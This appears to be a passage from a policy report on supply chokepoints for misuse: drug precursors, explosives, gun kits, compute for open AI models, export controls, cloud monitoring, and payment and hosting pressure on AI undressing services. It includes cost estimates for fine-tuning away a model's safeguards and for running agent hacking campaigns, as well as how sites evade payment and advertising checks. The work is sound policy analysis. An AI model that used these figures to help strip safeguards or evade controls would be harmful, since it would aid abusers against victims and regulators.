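A shortage probably contributed to the fall, particularly in 2024, but nobody has shown how much of it came from precursor control. Deaths appear to have fallen further in 2025, according to early data. This suggests that either the shortage lasted much longer than the one in 1995 or other causes were still reducing deaths.

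Trade data also leave the role of Mexican controls unclear. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, reports that observed precursor shipments declined as Mexico tightened its controls. Four months later, the institute's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found that the overall volume of shipments to Mexico had been broadly stable since 2020, but that the routes, companies and types of chemical had all changed. An inspector who kept watching the old routes could have seen a decline when shipments had only moved to other routes.

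### Explosives

Bombings are too rare in most countries for this kind of statistical study. If a country had ten serious attempts in the five years before a new rule and five in the five years after, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual cases.

Some cases show that reports from sellers can work. In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found that he was planning to build a bomb, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The order stood out because private individuals rarely bought that product from the supplier.

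The same year, Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo before shooting 69 others on the island of Utøya. He had registered a farm business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. Months before the attacks, Norwegian customs passed his name to the security service because he had bought a chemical from a Polish supplier, but the service didn't follow it up. Identity checks do little to stop a buyer with a convincing business, and reports of suspicious purchases help only if investigators have time to follow them up.

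Displacement also happens with chemical precursors. Afghanistan banned a common fertiliser in 2010 because insurgents were using it in bombs. The insurgents then smuggled it in from Pakistan and switched partly to another chemical. The European rules make casual purchases harder and create records for investigators, but nobody can say with much confidence how many attacks the rules have prevented.

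### The federal rule on gun kits

Gun kits resemble chemical precursors more than printed guns do, because customers have to buy them from a company. A kit contains a gun's parts, including an unfinished frame that the buyer completes at home. For years the federal government did not treat most kits as guns, so sellers didn't have to run background checks on buyers or stamp a serial number on the frame. Police recovered more than 92,000 privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023, most of them built from kits, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence.

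In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats most gun kits as firearms. A seller now needs a federal licence, must put a serial number on the kit, and must run a background check on the buyer. The ATF could identify the kits from the sellers' advertising, whereas a 3D printer designed to block guns would have to detect them by shape.

Gun owners and companies sued. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in 2023, but the Supreme Court kept it in force during the appeal. In March 2025 the justices upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that at least some kits clearly count as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, so the challenge to the rule as a whole failed. Sellers of less complete kits can still argue that the law doesn't cover their products.

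Police recoveries of privately made guns rose by less than 1% nationally in 2023, after years of rapid growth. Baltimore police recovered about a dozen in 2018, more than 500 in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to Dwyer and See (2025), in *Crackdown on do-it-yourself firearm kits is curbing ghost guns. Will it last?* Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024 in the cities it sampled. Polymer80 was once the largest kit company.

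The 43% figure covers one brand, and Everytown didn't specify in its announcement how many cities it comes from. The full study analysed 349,322 guns from 52 cities, 43 of which supplied five years of data. Recoveries of all crime guns were also falling, so some of the decline in Polymer80 guns would probably have happened anyway. Counts also vary with definitions and sources. The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* (2026) reports seven guns in Baltimore in 2018, while ABC News reported a dozen.

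The effect of the federal rule is also hard to separate from the effects of other events. Maryland banned the sale and possession of guns without serial numbers at about the same time. Several cities sued Polymer80, and the company closed in 2024. Daniel Webster, who studies gun policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the combination of federal, state and local rules likely caused the abrupt reversal in Baltimore. That is plausible, since recoveries had been rising steeply until the rules took effect, but a comparison with similar cities in states without their own bans would be stronger evidence.

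Not all retailers complied with the rule. In early 2025, The Trace checked 12 online retailers known for selling kits and found that at least four still offered them. Guns sold before the rule also stay in circulation. Half of the ordinary crime guns that the ATF traced between 2019 and 2023 had been sold more than three years before police recovered them, so a rule on new sales may take several years to have its full effect.

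### Did printed guns replace the kits?

Police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. In New York City alone the number rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, says printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest, which is consistent with displacement.

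Printed guns have probably replaced only some of the kits so far. Baltimore recovered about 200 fewer privately made guns in 2024 than in 2022, while recoveries of printed guns across all 20 cities rose by 293 over four years. The samples differ, so the difference between these figures is not a displacement rate, but they don't suggest that printed guns had replaced kits one for one by 2024.

Part of the rise in printed guns may also come from better counting, because more cities now record them separately and officers have had time to learn what they look like. The count also depends on the definition, since many "printed" guns have a printed frame and ordinary metal parts. Carlos Canino, a former ATF official, told the Washington Examiner that he rarely saw fully printed guns and that most of the untraceable guns police recover come from kits.

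Gun recoveries are an imperfect measure of harm. Police recovered at least 45,240 suspected privately made guns between 2016 and 2021, and investigators tied at least 692 of them, about 1.5%, to killings or attempted killings. Researchers in Switzerland and Canada examined more than 180 reports of crimes involving printed guns around the world and found only eight in which someone had fired one.

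Someone who can't buy a kit may get an ordinary gun instead of making one. Richard Marianos, another former ATF official, points out that criminals still get most of their guns through theft, burglary and people who buy on their behalf. Recovery figures for kits and printed guns would not show this switch. It could still help the police, since an ordinary gun usually has a serial number that they can trace to its first buyer.

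Sellers also adapt. After the rule, Defense Distributed concentrated on selling a desktop machine that cuts gun frames from blocks of metal. The rule had much less effect on home printing, because people can print the frame from ordinary plastic and buy many of the other parts at a hardware store.

### When control of an input lasts

The strongest controls acted on a few large suppliers. Two companies may have handled more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine in 1995, and one company dominated the market for gun kits. Closing such a company interrupts supply to thousands of people the authorities could never have found one by one. But the interruption is temporary if another company can take over, as happened within months with methamphetamine.

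Large sales are also easier to check than small ones. A wholesaler has relatively few customers and can ask why a small company needs several tonnes of a chemical. A pharmacist sees hundreds of people with colds, and a careful buyer can visit several shops or send friends. This probably helps explain why half of the wholesale controls worked and most of the retail ones did not.

How long an effect lasts depends mostly on how hard it is to switch to a substitute. Methamphetamine makers can change their chemicals and move production fairly easily, and the market usually recovered within two years. Giommoni and colleagues think cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternatives, which may explain the longer effects reported for those drugs. Printing is a reasonably good substitute for gun kits, but it takes more time and skill than assembling a kit, and many buyers seem not to have switched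 yet.

Controls on physical inputs have an important advantage over controls on information because a chemical supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer found the recipe in a book, on a website or through an open AI model. The same reasoning supports screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a capable model could help a user find a chemical that isn't on the control list or write a convincing explanation for an order, which would make both the list and the seller's questions less effective.

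Computer chips resemble printers more than chemicals in that a buyer can use a graphics card thousands of times without going back to the seller. A regulator may therefore get only one chance to check a buyer, but gets repeated chances to check someone who rents computing power, because renters have to keep paying for it.

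## Is computing power still a scarce input for misuse?

Computing power limits some uses of AI models far more than others. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, altering a published one may take a single chip, and running a small one takes only a gaming PC. American chip rules mainly address training, but people who misuse open models only have to alter or run them.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

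As a rule of thumb, training and fine-tuning take about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, while inference takes about two. The times below assume that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 10²⁶ | About 8,000 years |
| Fine-tune a model of 32 billion weights on 10 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | About 80 minutes |
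| Write a 1,000-token answer with that model | 6 × 10¹³ | Under a second of arithmetic |

In practice an answer takes longer, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for each new token.

A developer would need about 32,000 of these chips to finish the training run in three months. Leading developers need more because they also run many experiments. Experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a sum few criminals could afford.

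Even training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation each year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of about six annually. On that trend, matching the ability of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

Fine-tuning can take much more memory than inference, because the usual method stores several extra numbers for every weight. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights this way takes roughly 500 GB. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. In 2023, researchers used one such method, QLoRA, to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single chip with 48 GB of memory. This is one reason removing a model's safeguards costs thousands of dollars at most, instead of millions.

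### How much memory a model needs

The main obstacle to running a large model is usually memory. A simple sum gives the minimum:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, the weights of a 32-billion-weight model take up 16 GB of memory, those of a 120-billion-weight model 60 GB, and those of a trillion-weight model 500 GB. Running the model takes additional memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. The weights of Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model would take up 15.5 GB, but a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026), reports that the model actually uses about 20 GB. That still fits on a 24 GB gaming card, which can run the model at more than 30 tokens a second.

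| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the model | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 16 GB | One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | Under $2,500 in 2025 |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One workstation card with 96 GB | $8,000 to $10,000 in 2025 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight H100s with 80 GB each | $200,000 in early 2025 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,560 GB | Eight Nvidia B300s with 288 GB each | $300,000 in 2026 |

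The figure for Kimi K3 is the actual size of its files, 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), rather than the 1.4 TB the formula gives. The files are larger because K3's 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and some parts of a model usually use more than 4 bits per weight.

Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, states that the model has 896 "experts", or sections, and uses only 16 of them, plus two shared ones, for each token. It therefore uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 27 but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts. The technology site 爱范儿 calculates in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) that just holding the weights would take at least 25 Apple Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each. The links between them would probably be too slow for useful work.

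Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that 64 top chips would cost more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household's supply. But Moonshot's recommendation is presumably for companies with many users. A version of the Moonshot AI documentation lists a single Dell server with B300 chips as compatible, and eight of those chips have enough memory for the model's weights. At the same price per chip, eight would cost about $300,000.

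Someone who needs a large model for a few days would rent chips. At an illustrative $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $960 a day. Renting them for ten months would cost about as much as buying them.

A patient user could also keep the weights on an ordinary solid-state drive and read in the parts needed for each token. K3 uses about 52 GB of weights per token, and a fast drive reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take around seven seconds. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning and answer came to 5,000 tokens, the user would wait about ten hours. Keeping the most-used parts in the computer's main memory would shorten the wait. This method might be good enough for a person with one dangerous question, but it is useless for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps.

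### How soon leading abilities reach a home computer

Most people who misuse a model at home will choose one that fits on their computer, so the lag between the best models and those small enough for a gaming card matters. Epoch AI's latest estimate of this lag, from August 2025, is 6 to 12 months. In one of its comparisons, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model small enough for such a card, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concludes that any frontier ability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

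That conclusion is less certain for work done by agents. Small models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and long tasks need a lot of working memory. The estimate also predates Kimi K3, which has no official smaller versions. By contrast, when DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also published versions with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and 爱范儿 points out that most people who "ran R1" at home used one of those.

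*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090, the 32 GB gaming card that Epoch AI used as its example, will be able to run a model that matches GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the closed models in general ability when it came out, so the forecast implies a total lag of about two years. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it suggests that a home user may be able to match last year's test scores well before matching last year's best coding agent.

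### When misuse needs many chips

Generating one set of instructions or one fake image takes few tokens, but searching thousands of programs for weaknesses, or holding conversations with a million fraud victims, takes a great many. A group planning something on that scale can have a model's weights and still lack the computing power to carry it out.

A gaming graphics card that generates 30 tokens a second produces about 2.6 million a day. A hacking campaign with 1,000 agents, each generating 10 million tokens, would take that card more than ten years. Even if running many agents at once raised its output tenfold, the campaign would still take about a year, and defenders might have fixed many of the weaknesses by then.

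Money is the more flexible limit, because a group can rent chips. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, each attack cost roughly $1,000. At that rate, attacks on 1,000 security fixes would cost $1 million, which is beyond most lone offenders but affordable for a large ransomware group or a government. Criminals have hijacked cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency, and could also use them to run models.

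Zhang's scheme for describing possible attackers separates technical skill from money, organisation and infrastructure. A skilled student may know how to alter a model but be unable to run a thousand copies of it as agents. A criminal group may have the money but no one who can keep the agents working. Limits on computing power mainly affect people who have the skill and intent but lack money or infrastructure.

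These limits are also weakening. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, the $1 million campaign would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year later.

For now, though, chips are scarce enough to constrain even large companies. On 19 July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to a headline listed with 吕's *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. This shortage raises costs for criminals, but also for hospitals and small companies trying to defend themselves.

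### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence to supply them to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, even when those companies operate elsewhere. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, confirmed this requirement in June 2026 after confusion in the industry.

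Some chip sales to China are possible. Conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limit a chipmaker's shipments of a licensed product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

For years, export controls covered physical shipments of chips but not remote access, so a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the administration then acted through its own rule.

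BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions.

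"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in each calculation. Chips in separate data centres count together if the sites share work as a single system. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips of early 2025, so 12 million units is about 760 of those chips, or fewer of the newest ones. A company could presumably stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, but it would then struggle to use all the chips for one large training run.

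BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for an American company and the exporter reports the sale. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre limit. The rule also formally repeals the 2025 framework, which included controls on model weights.

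### Megaspeed and smuggling

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, shows why the government was worried. It rents computing power to Chinese companies, using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The new rule is meant to limit such rentals. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China. Shipping restricted chips there without a licence was already illegal.

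The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents then inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed's former leader, Alice Huang, is linked to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China, according to a headline listed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

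The allegations remain unproven, but at $40,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 175,000 chips, about 2,700 times as many as Moonshot recommends for running K3. A government that can take more than two years to investigate a suspected diversion of that size has little chance of noticing eight chips. Gomes cites a smaller case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the same price, that would be about 4,000 chips, enough for 500 eight-chip servers.

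### Whom the chip rules affect

Export controls and the November rule target foreign governments and large companies. Neither covers an American who rents eight chips from an American cloud company or a European with a gaming card. Even a Chinese company could rent about ten times the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends without reaching the new threshold, if they were of the early-2025 type.

The repealed 2025 framework also treated small users as low risk. A simplified exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 high-end chips. The drafters thought this amount posed no significant risk to national security. They were concerned with who could build a leading model, which takes more than 1,700 chips.

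The rules might still reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that publish the best open models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year. If that rate applies to a company, controls that cut its computing power by a factor *k* would delay it by ln *k* ÷ ln 6 years. Halving its computing power would delay it by less than five months, and cutting it to a tenth by about 15 months.

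The real delay could be shorter if the company finds other chips. 吕 reports that Moonshot's tests of K3 included chips from a supplier other than Nvidia. But Chinese alternatives are still limited. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chip controls may therefore help keep open models a few months further behind, which would also delay the people who misuse them, but the controls don't affect models that are already public.

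### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could check customers much more widely than the November rule requires. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

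The proposal would have missed much of the misuse of open models. It did not cover American customers, and its reporting duty applied to training models, not running them. A foreign fraudster who rented one server to run a downloaded model would have had to show identification, but the cloud company would have had no particular reason to report the rental.

A stricter rule could require identification from anyone who rents, say, eight data-centre chips. It would cover many students and small companies, and a careful criminal could evade it with a stolen identity, a front company or a provider in another country. But it would leave a record for investigators, as the chemical rules do, and would probably deter some people who don't want to be identified. It would also make large campaigns harder to hide, since a group that needed hundreds of chips would have to pass either many checks or a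 single demanding one.

### Checking where a chip is

Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that it can tell when they leave the countries they were sold to. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time and the message has to go both ways.

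A server in Kuala Lumpur could use a chip's reply time to confirm that it was not in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem further away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another device, and a slow network can make a chip that has not been smuggled seem too far away. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025.

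Location checks could have exposed chips that someone moved from Malaysia to China. They wouldn't reveal a Chinese company using chips that stayed in Malaysia, or a fraudster using a graphics card in Ohio, because in both cases the chips would be where they should be. Location checks would therefore help to enforce export controls but would reveal almost nothing about misuse.

### What a provider can see

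A company that rents out bare servers knows who is paying, how many chips they use, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It may also be able to recognise a large training run, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another for weeks. Recognising harmful inference is much harder, because a model does the same kind of arithmetic whether the text it writes is harmful or harmless.

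The provider would have to read the text to tell them apart. Many customers encrypt their data, and some recent chips can keep it encrypted in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. A rule that let cloud companies inspect everything would also take this protection away from banks and hospitals, which want it because they handle private records.

A company that runs the model for its customers can read their requests but often can't tell their purpose from the text. The services that refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in had the full log and still couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. There is also too much text for people to check. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day. If software flagged one token in a thousand, about 30 billion words would need checking each day. That would take 250,000 reviewers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight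 hours. Other AI models would therefore have to do nearly all the checking, and their mistakes would harm customers who had done nothing wrong.

Close monitoring also creates a store of private conversations that hackers can steal and governments can demand. A provider could reduce this risk by scanning requests automatically, keeping only those that look seriously dangerous, and releasing them to the police only with a court order. But it would then miss more misuse, especially by people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

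Some customers would leave rather than accept any scanning. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own computers, where a cloud company can't monitor them. A hospital that needed a very large model would find it expensive to run one itself, but someone whose plans needed only a 16 GB model could move to a gaming graphics card at little cost.

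## Do payment firms, app stores and hosted services give real leverage?

Unlike a private user, a business that sells access to a model relies on other companies to host its website, send it customers and collect payments. Regulators can put pressure on any of these companies, but the effect depends on how quickly the business can replace the one it loses.

### Who took the spammers' money

The best evidence comes from email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spammer needed to turn an email into a sale. The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and worked out which belonged to the same business. They tried to place 120 orders for pills, fake luxury goods and software, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer's records showed which bank had taken the money for the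 seller.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 orders that went through, and three banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. One company had also registered almost 40% of the web addresses. But a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar and rent a server for as little as $30 a month, whereas a new account for accepting cards took days or weeks to arrange. Banks were therefore a much better chokepoint than the companies that sold addresses.

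The card networks soon gave researchers a chance to test this. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began to make test purchases and complain about the sellers. The network would then identify the seller's bank and threaten it with fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales operations over two years, completing 429 orders through 30 banks. They recorded what happened after a seller stopped using a particular card account:

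| Next order from the same seller | Software, after a complaint (16 accounts) | Software, no complaint (44) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 13% | 41% | 9% | 35% |
| Went through a different bank | 50% | 41% | 78% | 47% |
| No later order succeeded | 38% | 18% | 13% | 18% |

Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, because one manufacturer pursued all of them and complained about each new account they opened. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for such software. Pharmacies mostly changed banks. They were no more likely to stop taking cards after a complaint than without one, but a forced move could cost a seller more than $1 million that the old bank had withheld to cover refunds and fines.

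The pharmacies also began disguising their sales. The share carrying a false business category, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10% at the start of the study to nearly 70% by the end. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to catch test buyers, but this also drove away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about a tenth of orders were being completed. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) later described middlemen who specialised in keeping card payments open for counterfeit sellers. Payment was a strong chokepoint only while someone with a grievance and the money to pursue it kept up the pressure.

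### What undressing services depend on

The closest equivalent for open AI models is the undressing service, which turns a photograph of someone into a sexual image without their consent. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of these services built on open-source models. Customers need no technical skill and may pay as little as $1 an image.

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found 181 sites that offered "nudify" tools, with about 40 million monthly visitors combined. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also cites a 2023 investigation that found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 services, so some of the apparent growth may come from a wider search. Income is harder to estimate. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put it at up to $36 million a year.

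These sites rely heavily on a few well-known companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the 181, and the hosting company Vercel served another 28. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that, of 85 sites examined in 2025, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. If all these companies acted together, they could disrupt much of the trade for a while. But an operator can move to another host quickly, as spammers did, and many have a spare site ready. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator.

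Losing a provider can still shut down a site that keeps irreplaceable data there. MrDeepFakes, a fake-pornography sharing site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), its operators blamed a service provider that had permanently cut them off and a loss of data that made it impossible to continue.

Payment is no longer as narrow a chokepoint as it was for spam. ISD found Square named on 39 of the sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the sites could take payment through them. Its researchers examined 28 of the busier sites closely and found card forms that led to cryptocurrency middlemen. The card company may see only a purchase from a currency exchange, even though the customer sees a familiar Visa checkout. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's internal currency, which people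 can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

One site with more than a million monthly visitors takes 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruits "dealers" to accept customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. In 2012, by contrast, McCoy and colleagues found that sellers who resorted to PayPal or Bitcoin did badly.

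These workarounds suggest that pressure on card payments has had some effect, since a site that could easily get an ordinary card account would have little reason to recruit dealers. Each extra step probably also loses some customers, though nobody has published figures on how many.

### Civitai's loss of card payments

Civitai, the site for sharing image models, had much more to lose than an anonymous undressing service because it had known managers and a prominent investor and wanted to stay in business openly. In May 2025 its card processor dropped the site for allowing AI-generated sexual content. Within days, Civitai banned models made to depict real people.

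Civitai had kept such models despite repeated press reports about their misuse, so money probably influenced the ban. But 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new American and European laws, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Civitai survived by turning to other kinds of payment, including cryptocurrency. Users reposted thousands of the banned models on Hugging Face.

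Card companies had the most influence over a company that was willing to change its rules to stay respectable, and they have less influence over operators who never intended to follow any rules.

### The objection that payment firms censor lawful work

Civitai's processor objected to sexual content in general, much of which was lawful. Two months later, video game shops faced similar pressure after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving those that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July 2025 Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed hundreds of titles and added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many unrelated to the campaign. It later restored the free ones to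 search.

Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, the company behind Steam, replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand. A developer whose game was removed could not easily tell who had made the decision, let alone appeal it.

Payment firms had faced similar demands for years. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) reports that the major card companies dropped websites that charged people to remove their police mug shots. Few people would miss those sites, but card companies could use the same power against an unpopular novelist. Tusikov's warning about informal agreements applies here too.

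The objection is much weaker for undressing services than for games. A legislature can define the forbidden service narrowly, and a payment firm can then act on a regulator's finding, with notice to the seller and a right of appeal. That would protect lawful businesses better than a vague rule about brand damage, but it would be slower. The spammers' banks were a useful target because a complaint could get an account closed within weeks, about as long as it took to open a new one. If a regulator needed six months for each order, the seller would usually have moved on by then.

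### Lawsuits, app stores and bans

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024 and later added others. By February 2026 the city had managed to serve papers on eight defendants, and two had settled. Eleven of the sites had shut down, at least in California, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Much of the difficulty is finding the owners. One of the busiest sites that ISD examined has company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law.

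In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a group of undressing apps called CrushAI, to keep its advertisements off Facebook and Instagram. Advertisements for such apps continued to appear, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 of them, for 11 tools, on Meta's platforms between 10 September and late 2025. Patane explains in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* that advertisers get past Meta's checks by promising "spicy" videos instead of nudity, and that some of their websites show a harmless page to automated reviewers and the real one to people.

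Even a complete advertising ban might not reduce traffic to undressing sites much. Display advertisements accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study, and social media links for another 3.6%. Search engines supplied 25%, and more than half of visits came from people who went straight to the site. Some of those people must have first heard of the site through an advertisement, but search engines look like the more promising target. In ISD's tests, Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to undressing apps on the first page of results.

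Traffic to ten leading sites that Indicator tracks did not fall after these measures, though it might have grown faster without them. The sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% on six months earlier, although Meta had filed its suit and MrDeepFakes had closed in between. Visits to the main address of one of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled from their earlier monthly average. ISD reports 161 million visits to its own top ten in the three months to February 2026, but this doesn't prove a surge because its list also includes general image editors and face-swap tools.

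App stores have had clearer success. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. Together these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though many presumably had other uses. The stores removed most of the apps. In March ISD could still find undressing apps with obvious search terms, but by June the same searches found none.

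A search of this kind detects only apps that advertise what they do. A photo editor that can be misused in the same way may carry an innocent description. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Google had rated one face-swapping app suitable for everyone before removing it. Phone users can also open an undressing site in a browser.

Several governments have now made the services themselves illegal or pushed them out:

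- Britain made it a crime in February 2026 to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. A further Act in April made it a crime to supply the tools. On 1 April, people in Britain could still reach 163 of ISD's 181 sites, which gives researchers a baseline for measuring the new law.
- Australia's online safety regulator formally warned a British company in 2025, and the company withdrew three popular undressing services from the country.
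- The European Union has banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making such images since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

American federal law doesn't go as far. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't ban the tools.

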